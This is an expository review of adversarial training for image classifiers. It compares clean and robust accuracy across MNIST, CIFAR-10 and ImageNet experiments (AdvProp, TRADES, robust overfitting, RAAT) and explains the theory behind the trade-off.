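Penalising the slope of the loss can help or hurt a deep network's performance on new images, and only experiments can show which. The clearest gains on images have come from using small perturbations to train networks large enough to overfit. Text models have also improved when trained with perturbations to the numbers that represent each word.

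### Handwritten digits

Goodfellow and colleagues used the "permutation-invariant" version of MNIST, in which the network gets no information about which pixels are neighbours. They started from a maxout network with 240 units per layer, trained with dropout. Adversarial training lowered its error from 0.94% to 0.84%, or ten fewer mistakes on the 10,000 test digits. Two equally good networks could easily differ by that much through chance.

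They then enlarged the network to 1,600 units per layer. Without adversarial training, the larger network overfitted slightly and its test error rose to 1.14%. They also changed the rule for ending training. The original maxout work used early stopping, which ended training once the error on a validation set (examples kept out of training) had not fallen for 100 epochs, or passes through the data. With adversarial training, the validation error levelled off and barely moved, so it gave little indication of when to stop. The error on adversarially altered validation digits was still changing, so Goodfellow and his co-authors used that instead. After choosing the number of epochs this way, they retrained on all 60,000 training digits.

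They repeated the final training five times with different random seeds. Four runs had a test error of 0.77% and one had 0.83%, an average of 0.782%. This is about 36 fewer mistakes than the same network made without adversarial training, a difference too large to be due to chance alone. The average was the lowest error then reported on this version of MNIST. However, it was not statistically distinguishable from the 0.79% of a deep Boltzmann machine (a network first trained to model the images themselves) fine-tuned with dropout.

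The control experiments are less complete than the main one. Goodfellow and colleagues list random noise among the simpler regularisers that failed to reproduce the effect, but for noise they report only the error on adversarial examples, not on clean digits. In another experiment, an ordinary maxout network gave some digit a probability above one half on 98% of images of pure Gaussian noise. The researchers then trained a network to reject all such images. This neither harmed performance on real digits nor significantly lowered the test error, so correcting the network's behaviour far from the data was not enough to produce the improvement.

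It also mattered where in the network Goodfellow and colleagues applied the perturbation. Szegedy and his co-authors had found that perturbing the hidden layers regularised best, but their network's units had bounded outputs. The outputs of maxout units have no upper bound, and training made the hidden values so large that a perturbation of fixed size had little effect. Perturbing the input avoids this. Perturbing the last hidden layer caused underfitting, which Goodfellow and colleagues expected because only a single linear layer follows it, and that layer lacks the capacity to resist the attack.

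### Adversarial training in place of dropout

Because these networks also used dropout, the experiment did not show what adversarial training could do alone. Nøkland (2015), in *Improving Back-Propagation by Adding an Adversarial Gradient*, removed dropout, weight decay and early stopping, and trained on FGSM examples only, with no clean digits in the mix. He used ε = 0.08 on MNIST, about a third of the earlier budget. For networks with two hidden layers of 800 units, he compared his results with published figures for ordinary training:

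| Type of hidden unit | Ordinary training | FGSM examples only |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 1.60% | 1.00% |
| Hyperbolic tangent | 1.49% | 1.01% |
| Rectified linear (ReLU) | 1.40% | 0.78% |

Each of Nøkland's results is an average over five runs. His networks never trained on a clean digit, but their error on the clean training digits still fell to zero. The ordinary results come from other people's work, which used different training settings, and Nøkland used the test set in his initial experiments before switching to a validation set. The improvements are large enough that neither problem is likely to explain them. Virtual adversarial training, a variant that needs no labels, had by then reached a test error of 0.64%.

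He offered an explanation based on margins, which he called speculation. Ordinary training can leave the boundary between two classes very close to a training example, as long as the example is on the correct side. An FGSM perturbation moves the example roughly towards the nearest boundary. If the network learns to classify the moved example correctly, the boundary has to move away from the original. By the next epoch a different boundary may be the nearest, so over time the margin grows wherever it was too small. Random noise pushes the boundary back in every direction at once, which may use up capacity that a limited network needs for the directions that matter.

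CIFAR-10 gave a more mixed picture. Nøkland tested a fully connected network and a convolutional one (which applies the same small filters across the whole image). He prepared the images either by simple scaling or by whitening, which removes the correlations between pixels. The test errors, again averaged over five runs, were:

| Training method | Fully connected, simple scaling | Convolutional, whitened | Convolutional, simple scaling |
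|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.57% | 14.50% | 15.65% |
| Dropout | 39.51% | 12.97% | 15.95% |
| Adversarial | 38.87% | 13.62% | 17.09% |
| Both | 39.00% | 12.55% | 16.00% |

In the fully connected network, adversarial training lowered the error slightly more than dropout did, and adding dropout to it gave no further improvement. In the convolutional network with whitened images, it lowered the error less than dropout did, but combining the two worked best. With simple scaling, both methods raised the convolutional network's error, adversarial training by almost one and a half percentage points, so it resembled dropout in its failures too. The convolutional results are more relevant in practice because those networks had less than half the error of the fully connected one, and their benefit from adversarial training depended on how the images were prepared.

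### AdvProp

ImageNet is a much harder test, with 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. Until 2019, adversarial training with labels had generally lowered accuracy on it, and gains on larger datasets had come only from semi-supervised methods. In *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019) suspected that accuracy fell because training mixed clean and adversarial images, whose statistics differ.

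They first trained on adversarial and clean images in separate phases, using EfficientNets, a family of convolutional networks that runs from the small B0 to the large B7. A B3 trained only on PGD examples had an accuracy of 78.2% on clean images, compared with 81.7% after ordinary training. When they trained on adversarial examples for 175 epochs and then finished with clean images, B3 came within 0.2 points of its accuracy after ordinary training, and B7 exceeded its own by 0.3 points. A network could evidently learn something useful from adversarial examples, but the final clean phase might overwrite part of it.

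Their main method, AdvProp, trains on both kinds of images at the same time and separates them inside the network's batch-normalisation layers. Such a layer takes a value z that the network has computed for each image, and replaces it with

$$\gamma\,\frac{z-\mu}{\sigma}+\beta$$

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of z over the current batch, and γ and β are two numbers that the network learns. This keeps the values in a steady range. At test time, when there may be no batch, the layer uses running averages of μ and σ from training. If half the batch is adversarial, μ and σ describe a blend that fits neither half. AdvProp therefore gives each of these layers a second, auxiliary set of statistics and learned numbers. A training step runs as follows:

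1. Take a batch of clean images and run PGD on them, with the network using its auxiliary batch normalisation, to get an adversarial copy of the batch.
2. Compute the loss on the clean batch with the main batch normalisation.
3. Compute the loss on the adversarial batch with the auxiliary batch normalisation.
4. Add the two losses and update the network. All other weights are shared, so they learn from both batches.

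After training, the auxiliary set is discarded and the network classifies every image with the main one. The auxiliary set increases B7's number of parameters by only 0.5%.

The attack budget was between 1 and 4 on the 0–255 scale. The table gives accuracy on the ImageNet validation images.

| Network | Ordinary training | AdvProp, ε = 1 | AdvProp, ε = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B0 | 77.3% | 77.6% | 77.1% |
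| EfficientNet-B3 | 81.7% | 81.8% | 81.8% |
| EfficientNet-B5 | 83.7% | 84.3% | 84.3% |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 84.5% | 85.0% | 85.2% |

With the best attack budget for each network, AdvProp raised accuracy by at most 0.4 points on networks smaller than B4 and by at least 0.6 points on larger ones. The smallest network did best with the weakest attack and the largest with the strongest. Xie and colleagues chose the best budget on the same images they used to report accuracy, which slightly overstates the gains. This matters most for the gains of 0.2 or 0.3 points on small networks. AdvProp also raised the accuracy of a still larger network, B8, from 84.8% to 85.5%. That was a record at the time for training without extra data, and it beat a network with 9.4 times as many parameters that had first trained on 3.5 billion Instagram images.

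The gains were larger on unusual images. On ImageNet-A, a set of 7,500 unaltered photographs chosen because they are hard to classify, B7's accuracy rose from 37.7% to 44.7%. On Stylized-ImageNet, which replaces the texture of each image but keeps its shapes, it rose from 21.8% to 26.6%. B0 gained only 0.4 and 1.5 points on these two sets.

The exact form of the attack made little difference. B7 reached 85.3% accuracy without the projection step, when only the number and size of the steps limited the perturbation. Keeping separate statistics for clean and adversarial images clearly mattered in small networks. Under the ε = 4 attack, B0's accuracy was 0.9 points lower when both kinds of image shared one set. Adding a third set for images distorted by the usual data augmentation (random rotation, shearing and so on) raised B0 from 77.6% to 77.9% but left B7 unchanged. Later work cited in *Fast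 AdvProp* (Mei, Han and colleagues, 2022) suggests that the separate γ and β matter more than the separate means and deviations, so the original explanation may be only partly right.

### The cost of AdvProp, and a cheaper version

An AdvProp training step with five PGD steps takes about seven times as much computation as an ordinary training step. Constructing the adversarial images accounts for five of the seven parts, training on them for one, and training on the clean images for one. Mei and colleagues repeated the experiment on ResNet-50, an older and widely used convolutional network, and looked for ways to reduce the computation. The last column of the table is an error measure for corrupted images, so lower is better.

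| Training of ResNet-50 | Computation | ImageNet accuracy | Corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1× | 76.2% | 58.5 |
| AdvProp, five attack steps | 7× | 77.0% | 52.0 |
| AdvProp, one attack step | 3× | 77.5% | 54.3 |
| AdvProp, five attack steps, shortened to 15 epochs | 1× | 66.8% | 66.2 |
| AdvProp, one attack step, shortened to 35 epochs | 1× | 73.9% | 59.6 |
| Fast AdvProp | 1× | 76.5% | 56.4 |

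One attack step gave higher clean accuracy than five but worse results on corrupted images. AdvProp's advantage depends on extra computation. In a shortened run with the same total computation as ordinary training, the original method was more than nine points worse. The shortened runs don't show how well an ordinary network would have done with seven times the computation.

Fast AdvProp keeps the separate batch normalisation and changes almost everything else:

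- Only 20% of the images in each batch become adversarial, and the network does not also train on their clean versions.
- The attack takes one step, from a random starting point.
- The backward pass that computes the attack also supplies a gradient for the weights, so it is no longer pure overhead.
- The number of epochs falls from 105 to 87 to pay for the remaining cost.

With the reused gradient, the network's training accuracy reached 88.0% on adversarial images but only 73.3% on clean ones, although the adversarial images should have been harder. Batch normalisation was leaking information between images in the same batch, which the network used to recognise them. Mei and colleagues stopped this by shuffling the adversarial images between processors. They also halved the weight of the images involved in the attack, since each of these counted twice, and rescaled the gradients so that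 all parts of the network learned at a similar speed. Without the last two corrections, Fast AdvProp had no advantage over ordinary training.

With them, clean accuracy rose by 0.3 points on ResNet-50 and ResNet-152 and did not change on ResNet-101. The corruption error fell by 2.1 points on ResNet-50, 3.0 on ResNet-101 and 2.5 on ResNet-152. In object detection, where the network must also locate the objects, accuracy did not change on clean images and rose from 17.6% to 19.0% on corrupted ones. With equal training compute, little of the benefit on clean images remains, but the networks still handle corrupted images better.

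### Corrupted images

The CIFAR10-C and ImageNet-C test sets measure this second benefit. They contain the ordinary test images with 15 kinds of damage, such as noise, blur, fog and compression, each at five levels of severity. The damage is not chosen to fool a particular network, so these sets measure accuracy when conditions change rather than resistance to an attacker.

Yi, Hou and colleagues (2021), in *Improved OOD Generalization via Adversarial Training and Pre-training* ("OOD" stands for out-of-distribution), gave a theoretical reason to expect an improvement. They proved that if small perturbations of the training inputs barely change a model's loss, its error is also limited on any new distribution close enough to the original. Closeness is roughly how far each image must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. The guarantee becomes uninformative for distant distributions.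 Their example is the shift from photographs to cartoons, which changes most pixels.

They tested this on ResNet-34 networks trained only on perturbed images. On CIFAR-10 the perturbations were small, limited to 2/12 in the ℓ2 norm and 2/255 in the ℓ∞ norm. The ℓ∞ limit was a quarter of the one Mądry and his co-authors had used. The table shows accuracy for a selection of the 15 corruptions at the highest severity.

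| CIFAR-10 test images | Ordinary training | ℓ2 adversarial training | ℓ∞ adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 94.8% | 94.9% | 93.5% |
| Average of all 15 corruptions | 57.8% | 71.0% | 73.8% |
| Gaussian noise | 34.8% | 70.4% | 80.2% |
| Defocus blur | 59.9% | 72.8% | 77.7% |
| Pixelation | 42.9% | 79.8% | 86.0% |
| Brightness | 90.7% | 89.4% | 88.2% |
| Fog | 67.0% | 51.1% | 41.0% |
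| Contrast | 36.8% | 19.5% | 16.1% |

The average combines opposite effects, with accuracy more than doubling on Gaussian noise but falling by about half on contrast changes. Yi and colleagues suggested that fog, contrast and brightness changes narrow the range of pixel values, so that a perturbation of fixed size becomes large relative to that range. Consistent with this, the best training budget was smaller for these three corruptions than for the others. For every group of corruptions, accuracy rose and then fell as the budget increased. The pattern was similar at milder severities but the differences were smaller, so the figures in the table are close to the best case for adversarial training.

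On ImageNet-C, average accuracy over all severities rose from 15.0% to 36.3% with ℓ2 training and to 33.4% with ℓ∞ training, and accuracy did not fall on any type of corruption. The gains are probably smaller than they look, because the ordinary network did surprisingly badly. Changes in brightness alone cut its accuracy from 74% to 34%, whereas they barely affected an ordinary network on CIFAR-10, even at the highest severity.

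Adversarial training can also help when it is used only in pre-training. Yi and colleagues pre-trained networks on ImageNet, then fine-tuned them on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way. The average accuracy on corrupted images was 69.7% after ordinary pre-training and 70.6% or 70.7% after adversarial pre-training. Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 itself had a much larger effect.

### Vision transformers

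Most of these results concern convolutional networks. Many newer image classifiers are vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and process them as a sequence. They normally have no batch normalisation, so AdvProp's second set of statistics does not carry over directly. *Universal Pyramid Adversarial Training for Improved ViT Performance* (2023) reports that adversarial training can still improve their accuracy on both clean and out-of-distribution images. The perturbation is a sum of patterns at several scales, from coarse blocks down to single pixels. An earlier version computed a separate perturbation for each image. The universal version shares its patterns across images, which made training up to 70% faster for a similar gain in accuracy.

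*Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) trains a standard vision transformer against five-step PGD with a small perturbation budget, on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet. More training examples, or a stronger signal relative to the noise, lowered the error on both clean and attacked test images. All the models compared were adversarially trained, so the results do not show that adversarial training gives lower error than ordinary training.

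*A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) uses the word "adversarial" more loosely, for fine-tuning on images with a fixed amount of blur or noise. Models tuned on blurred images got better at new blurred images, and the same held for noise, but neither gain carried over to the other type. Yi and colleagues, by contrast, trained on small worst-case perturbations and improved accuracy on both noise and blur. The two experiments differ in too many ways for a strict comparison, but they fit the view that a network learns something from worst-case perturbations that it does not learn from a fixed distortion.

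### Conditions for a gain

Spare capacity is the best-supported explanation. On B7, training on a plain mixture of clean and adversarial images with shared batch normalisation beat ordinary training by 0.6 points, while on B0 it was about a point worse. Xie and colleagues also measured how differently a trained network treats the two kinds of images by classifying clean images with the auxiliary statistics instead of the main ones. This lowered accuracy by 3.4 points on B0 but only 1.9 on B7, so the larger network had come closer to a single representation that served both. Size alone is not enough, however, since on ResNet-200, the largest ResNet they tried, the plain mixture still lost 1.4 points, whereas AdvProp gained 0.8.

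The budget has to suit the network. Xie and colleagues named the larger budget (ε = 16) and weaker networks used in earlier ImageNet attempts as likely reasons those attempts failed. Raising ε from 4 to 6 lowered even B7's accuracy with shared statistics, from 85.1% to 85.0%, though with AdvProp it rose slightly to 85.3%. A budget can also have a small effect when the number itself is not small, as with the 0.25 used on MNIST.

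The evidence that adversarial training helps more when training data are scarce is indirect. It removed almost a third of the large maxout network's errors on MNIST, while AdvProp removed less than a twentieth of B7's errors on ImageNet, which has 20 times as many training images, but the tasks and networks also differ. Results with other regularisers also support the idea, since these methods leave less overfitting for adversarial training to reduce. On B7, ordinary data augmentation alone added 0.5 points and AdvProp alone added 0.9, but the two together added only 1.2. When Mei and colleagues combined Fast AdvProp with Mixup or CutMix, which blend pairs of training images, clean accuracy stayed about the same and only the results on altered images improved.

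B3 lost 3.5 points without clean images in the training mix, which suggests that they are usually necessary on ImageNet. They are not always necessary on other datasets. Nøkland left out clean digits and still lowered the error on MNIST, and the ℓ2-trained network of Yi and colleagues did as well on clean CIFAR-10 images as an ordinarily trained one. Both used small budgets, which keep the altered images close to the clean ones.

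Networks trained for robustness seldom meet these conditions. *VanillaBench* (2026) compares them with ordinary networks of the same or similar architecture and finds that the robustly trained networks still have substantially lower accuracy on clean images. Its ImageNet comparison uses an attack budget of 4, the same as AdvProp's for B7, so a small budget alone does not prevent this loss.

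## Where adversarial training raises the error on ordinary data

Adversarial training often makes a network less accurate on unaltered images, and CIFAR-10 is the best-known case. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2019) compares the training and test accuracy of an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one. The test figures for the adversarially trained network match those reported by Mądry and his colleagues.

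| CIFAR-10 accuracy | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Test images, clean | 95.2% | 87.3% |
| Test images, under attack | 3.5% | 45.8% |
| Training images, clean | 100% | 100% |
| Training images, under attack | not reported | 100% |

Both networks classify every clean training image correctly, and the adversarially trained one also gets every attacked training image right. The 7.9-point drop in accuracy therefore appears only on new images. On clean images, the gap between training and test accuracy grew from 4.8 to 12.7 points, although a regulariser is meant to narrow it.

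### A small loss on ImageNet

In early experiments on ImageNet, adversarial training caused a smaller drop in accuracy on clean images. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, trained Inception v3, a convolutional network, on batches of 32 images. They altered half the images in each batch and gave each of these 0.3 times the weight of a clean one. The budget varied at random from image to image, up to 16 on the 0–255 pixel scale, because networks trained with a single budget resisted only attacks of that size.

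Each perturbation was one gradient step towards the class to which the network assigned the lowest probability. Kurakin and his co-authors avoided FGSM because it uses the true label, and a network trained with it learned to infer that label from the perturbation. The network then classified altered images more accurately than clean ones, an effect they named label leaking.

Adversarial training lowered accuracy on clean data from 78.4% to 77.6%. The drop was slightly smaller in a deeper version of the network, from 78.7% to 78.1%. Under the one-step attack with a budget of 16, adversarial training raised the smaller network's accuracy from 29.5% to 73.9%, but the trained network's accuracy was only 1.5% when the attack took many steps.

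Goodfellow had found the opposite effect on MNIST two years earlier, and the three researchers offered a possible explanation. On a small dataset, the gap between training and test error is the main problem, so a regulariser helps. The best ImageNet networks of the time still made many mistakes on their training images, so a regulariser could raise the training error by more than it narrowed the gap. They recommended adversarial training for models that overfit or need protection from attackers.

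The smaller loss in the deeper network fits this explanation, as do AdvProp's later gains on large networks. But it cannot account for the CIFAR-10 results, where the training error stayed at zero and the gap between training and test error grew.

### Features that an attacker can reverse

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, argued that the two aims may conflict even with unlimited data. They constructed a problem with two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1, in which every example has one strong feature and d weak ones:

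- The strong feature equals y with probability p, for example 0.95, and −y otherwise.
- Each weak feature equals ηy plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, where η is a small number.

A single weak feature barely predicts the label, but the noise cancels when a classifier averages many of them. With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the sign of the average is correct for 99.9% of examples. An ℓ∞ attack that changes each feature by at most 2η = 0.06 can shift the mean of every weak feature from ηy to −ηy, which reduces the same classifier's accuracy to 0.1%. This change is far too small to flip the sign of the strong feature, which is always 1 or −1, so a classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time with or without the attack.

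No classifier can combine the two advantages. To exceed 95%, it has to follow the weak features in some of the cases where they contradict the strong one. But an attacked example looks exactly like such a case, with a correct strong feature and reversed weak ones. Tsipras and colleagues proved that a classifier with a clean error of δ has a robust accuracy of at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

For p = 0.95 the factor is 19, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% clean accuracy can have at most 76%.

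They found a similar pattern in linear classifiers trained on MNIST. Ordinary training gave some weight to pixels only weakly related to the class, while adversarial training ignored them. Ordinary training on the strongly related pixels alone also produced a robust classifier. As they added more weakly related pixels, clean accuracy rose and robustness fell.

The theorem assumes that no classifier is both highly accurate and robust. In *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) objected that people seem to be a counterexample for photographs, since perturbations at the usual budgets are almost invisible to them. Tsipras and colleagues had anticipated this objection and replied that people do worse than networks on some benchmarks, possibly because networks use fragile features that people ignore. Even if an accurate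 and robust classifier exists, present networks may get part of their accuracy from fragile features, and would lose that part when adversarial training makes those features unusable.

### Too few examples for a more complicated function

The 2019 paper by Raghunathan and her co-authors describes a problem in which the best possible predictor is both accurate and robust, yet adversarial training still raises the clean error. The input is a single number, usually a whole number such as 0, 1 or 2, and occasionally a value slightly above or below a whole number. The target output is the nearest whole number plus some noise. Plotted without the noise, the correct function looks like a staircase, with a flat step around each whole number.

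With few training examples, nearly all the inputs are whole numbers, and a straight line fits them. Ordinary training finds this line, which is also nearly right at whole numbers missing from the training set. Adversarial training requires the output to stay constant around each training input, so it has to fit flat steps, and the fitted curve can be far off on steps that contain no training example. The higher error is not a failure of optimisation, because the loss is convex and training can find the best solution under either objective.

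With enough examples to cover every step, adversarial training eventually has the lower error, because it also gives the correct output for the rare inputs between whole numbers. If the correct output is the same everywhere, the robust function is a flat line, and adversarial training has the lower error at every sample size. In this setting, adversarial training lowers the error when the robust function is simple and raises it when the function is complicated and data are scarce.

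Their 2020 paper gives an exact account for linear regression without noise, when there are fewer examples than weights and training picks the smallest weights that fit. For example, if the true weights are (1, 0, 2) and the only training example is (0, 0, 1), with output 2, ordinary training returns (0, 0, 2). Adding the example (1, 1, 0), with its correct output of 1, changes the result to (0.5, 0.5, 2). The first weight is now closer to its true value, but the second, which was correct, is now wrong.

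The effect on the error depends on how large each input typically is in new data. If the inputs are uncorrelated, the squared error of each weight counts in proportion to the average square of its input:

| Average square of inputs 1 and 2 | Error without the extra example | Error with it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 and 10 | 1 | 2.75 |

So a correctly labelled extra example can more than double the error. In general, the reduction in error from adding examples is

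$$v^\top \Sigma v + 2\,w^\top \Sigma v$$

where v is the part of the true weights that only the added examples reveal, w is the part that remains hidden, and Σ is the matrix of average products of the inputs. The first term is a benefit and never negative. The second is negative if the added examples push the hidden weights in a costly direction. In the second row of the table, the terms are 2.75 and −4.5, so the error rises by 1.75. The error cannot rise if Σ is the identity matrix, or if the training examples together reveal all the weights.

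Both papers report the same trend on CIFAR-10, which supports the finite-data explanation. As the researchers trained on larger parts of the dataset, the difference in clean error between adversarial and ordinary training shrank. They extrapolated that it would disappear with enough data, which is plausible but goes beyond what they measured. Adding unlabelled images also reduced the difference.

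Tsipras and colleagues had reported the opposite trend, in which adversarial training improved clean accuracy when the training set was small, most clearly on MNIST, and lowered it when the set was large. Raghunathan and her co-authors found that adversarial training never did worse than standard training on MNIST, and attributed the disagreement to their choice of initial weights, which made optimisation easier. The two groups' trends on CIFAR-10 are harder to reconcile.

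The perfect training accuracy on CIFAR-10 shows that the network is flexible enough, but it does not settle the question either, because a network that can memorise its training images would reach 100% even if the two aims conflicted on new ones. The two explanations are compatible, and each may account for part of the drop in accuracy.

### Perturbations that reduce information about the class

An attacker who is allowed large enough perturbations can change what an image shows, which makes its original label wrong. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) gives a simple example. The inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, divided into intervals of width ε that alternate between two classes. A perturbation of size ε can move any input into an interval of the other class. The perfect classifier therefore has an error of 0% on clean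 data and 100% under attack, while a classifier that always gives the same answer is wrong 50% of the time in both cases.

The usual budgets on photographs are far below this point. But visible changes, such as a sticker on a sign or poor lighting on a bird, can make the class harder to recognise without changing it. Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2023) studied such changes in *Why Adversarial Training Can Hurt Robust Accuracy* and found that, with few training examples, adversarial training can raise the error even under the attack used in training.

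They proved this for linear classifiers with more inputs than examples. The first input is r/2 for one class and −r/2 for the other, and all other inputs are noise. The attacker may change only the first input, by up to ε. Training against this attack is equivalent to moving every training example ε closer to the true boundary, which reduces the separation between the classes from r to r − 2ε. The classifier with the largest margin then gives the first input a weight proportional to r − 2ε, while the total weight on the noise stays the same before the weights are rescaled to unit length. With r = 12 and ε = 4.5, the useful weight shrinks to a quarter of its size relative to the noise. The noise inputs separate the few training examples only by coincidence, so they don't help classify new ones. Both the clean error and the error under attack rise steadily as the ε used in training increases.

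Clarysse and his co-authors tested this on photographs of land birds and water birds, with an attack that changed the lighting on the bird. When they trained on only 20 images, allowing larger lighting changes in training meant that the attack changed slightly fewer predictions, but the clean error rose so much that the total error under attack also went up. With more training images, adversarial training had a lower error under attack than standard training. The experiment therefore supports a warning only about adversarial training on small datasets with attacks aimed at the object itself.

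### TRADES and the choice of a trade-off

If some loss of clean accuracy is unavoidable in practice, a user may at least want to choose its size. TRADES, the method that Zhang and his co-authors proposed, has a setting for this. It starts from an identity. An attacked image is misclassified either because the network is already wrong on the clean image or because the clean image is right but too close to a decision boundary. The error under attack is therefore the clean error plus a "boundary error", and TRADES has one term for each. In the notation of Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, the objective is

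$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[L(\theta,x,y)+\beta\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x)\,\|\,p_\theta(x+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

Here pθ(x) is the network's list of class probabilities for x, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one list of probabilities is from another and is zero when they are equal. If a perturbation changes the probabilities of two classes from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.6 and 0.4, the predicted class stays the same, but the divergence is 0.23. This is the penalty with β = 1, and with β = 6 the penalty is 1.36, compared with a clean loss of 0.11.

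TRADES uses PGD to search for the worst perturbation, starting from a slightly noisy copy of the image. It doesn't start from the clean image because the divergence there is zero, its lowest possible value, so its gradient is also zero. TRADES uses the label only in the first term of its loss, whereas ordinary adversarial training compares the prediction on the altered image with the label.

With β = 0 the method reduces to ordinary training. As β grows, the network gives up clean accuracy to make its predictions more stable, and in the limit it may give the same answer for every image, as in the example with strips. Zhang and his co-authors measured the effect on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, under a 20-step PGD attack with a budget of about 8:

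| β | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 0.2 | 89.6% | 37.7% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 2 | 85.2% | 48.2% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

As β rises, each point of accuracy gained under attack comes with a larger loss of clean accuracy. Raising β from 0.1 to 1 lowered clean accuracy by 4.3 points and raised accuracy under attack by 18.2. Raising it from 1 to 5 lowered clean accuracy by another 5.3 points and added only 6.0 under attack. On MNIST, with a perturbation budget of 0.1, raising β over the same range lowered clean accuracy by only a quarter of a point, so the size of the trade-off depends heavily on the task.

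With a larger network, TRADES also appeared to improve the trade-off itself. At β = 1, its accuracy was 88.6% on clean data and 49.1% under attack, compared with 87.3% and 47.0% for the network from Mądry's group. At β = 6, it had 84.9% and 56.6%. However, part of this advantage over earlier adversarial training came from when the researchers stopped training.

### Robust overfitting

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and his co-authors and tracked the test error under attack throughout training. They reduced the learning rate after 100 and 150 epochs. Shortly after the first reduction, the error under attack fell to 43.2%. It then rose to 51.4% by the end of training, while the loss on attacked training images kept falling. They called this robust overfitting. Test error rarely rises like this in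 ordinary training of deep networks, so practitioners usually train for as long as they can.

The same happened on other datasets. The table gives test errors under PGD with an ℓ∞ budget.

| Dataset | Budget (0–255 scale) | Lowest error during training | Error at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (photographed house numbers) | 8 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 8 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
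| ImageNet | 4 | 62.7% | 85.5% |

TRADES overfits too. Its published error of 43.4% came from an early checkpoint, a copy of the network saved partway through training. When Rice and her co-authors ran the public code to the end, the error rose to 50.6%. They then applied early stopping to plain PGD training, using the test set to choose the best checkpoint. With the same network design and attack as the published TRADES result, its error was 42.3%, slightly lower than that of TRADES. They concluded that most of the progress reported since Mądry's work was no larger than the gain from stopping early.

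Choosing a checkpoint by its test error makes the result look better than it is. Rice and her co-authors therefore also held back 1,000 training images and used the error on attacked versions of them to decide when to stop training. For a smaller network, the checkpoint chosen this way had a test error of 46.9%, compared with 46.7% for the best checkpoint. Goodfellow and his co-authors had used a similar rule on MNIST, but their aim was to lower the clean error.

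Other regularisers were poor substitutes for early stopping. The same small network, trained to the end with the best setting of each, had these errors under attack:

- 48.8% with cutout, which hides a random square of each image;
- 49.1% with mixup;
- 53.0% with an ℓ1 penalty on the weights;
- 55.2% with weight decay.

Of these methods, only extra unlabelled data brought much further improvement when combined with early stopping, lowering the best error to 40.2%. Wider networks had lower errors under attack, but the error still rose late in training at every width.

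Dong and his co-authors attributed robust overfitting to the labels. A standard label gives the correct class a probability of one, however ambiguous the image is. Some training images lie close to the boundary between two classes, and a much less confident label may be more appropriate for their altered versions. Late in training, the network memorises the confident labels. To test whether networks can memorise labels this way, Dong's team assigned random labels to the CIFAR-10 images. TRADES still reached nearly 100% accuracy on the attacked training images. PGD training failed to converge because its gradients were too unstable, but it succeeded when the team began with the clean loss and phased in the adversarial loss. Penalising overconfident predictions removed much of the overfitting, which supports their explanation but doesn't rule out other causes.

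### What recent methods recover

A newer explanation is that adversarial training can leave useful features unlearned. Zhou and Pei (2025), in *Revisiting the Relationship between Adversarial and Clean Training*, considered classes with two useful features each, where 60% of images contain both and the rest contain only one. In ordinary training, a network that has learned one feature always lowers its error by learning the other, because it can then classify the images that lack the first. Under attack, a partly learned second feature also gives the attacker something new to exploit, including in images that the network already classifies correctly. If this harm outweighs the benefit, the network does not learn the second feature, and it misclassifies clean images that contain only that feature.

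The argument relies on a simplified model of how networks learn, with values that Zhou and Pei chose for illustration. But it suggests a remedy, which is to guide adversarial training with an ordinarily trained network, since that network has learned both features. Several earlier methods did this by replacing the standard labels with such a network's predictions, while others avoided those predictions as harmful. Zhou and Pei suggested that the guidance helps only if the adversarially trained network can learn from it, so a method must also make the features easier to learn.

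Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, looked instead at training images close to a decision boundary, which they defined as correctly classified images that an attack with a tenth of the usual perturbation size could flip. Reducing the training perturbations of these images to that tenth, or to zero, hardly changed robust accuracy, and a suitable small perturbation improved clean accuracy. Shrinking the perturbations of all the other correctly classified images removed much of the robustness. Full-sized perturbations near the boundary thus seem to lower clean accuracy while adding little robustness.

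Their method, RAAT, uses smaller perturbations for the boundary images and adds a consistency penalty:

1. Make two randomly altered versions of an image by ordinary data augmentation.
2. Attack each version, and blend the two attacked images.
3. Penalise the network if its prediction for the blend differs from the same blend of its predictions for the two unattacked versions.

Wang and colleagues tested the networks with AutoAttack, a fixed set of attacks that researchers run with default settings so that results can be compared across papers. AutoAttack is usually harder to resist than PGD alone, so these figures are not comparable with the PGD results above. The table shows CIFAR-10 results with an ℓ∞ budget of 8. RPAT is a competing method from 2025, and RAAT# combines RAAT with training techniques from other recent work, such as averaging the weights over time.

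| Network | Method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | PGD training | 82.9% | 46.7% |
| ResNet-18 | TRADES | 79.7% | 47.6% |
| ResNet-18 | RAAT | 83.7% | 47.9% |
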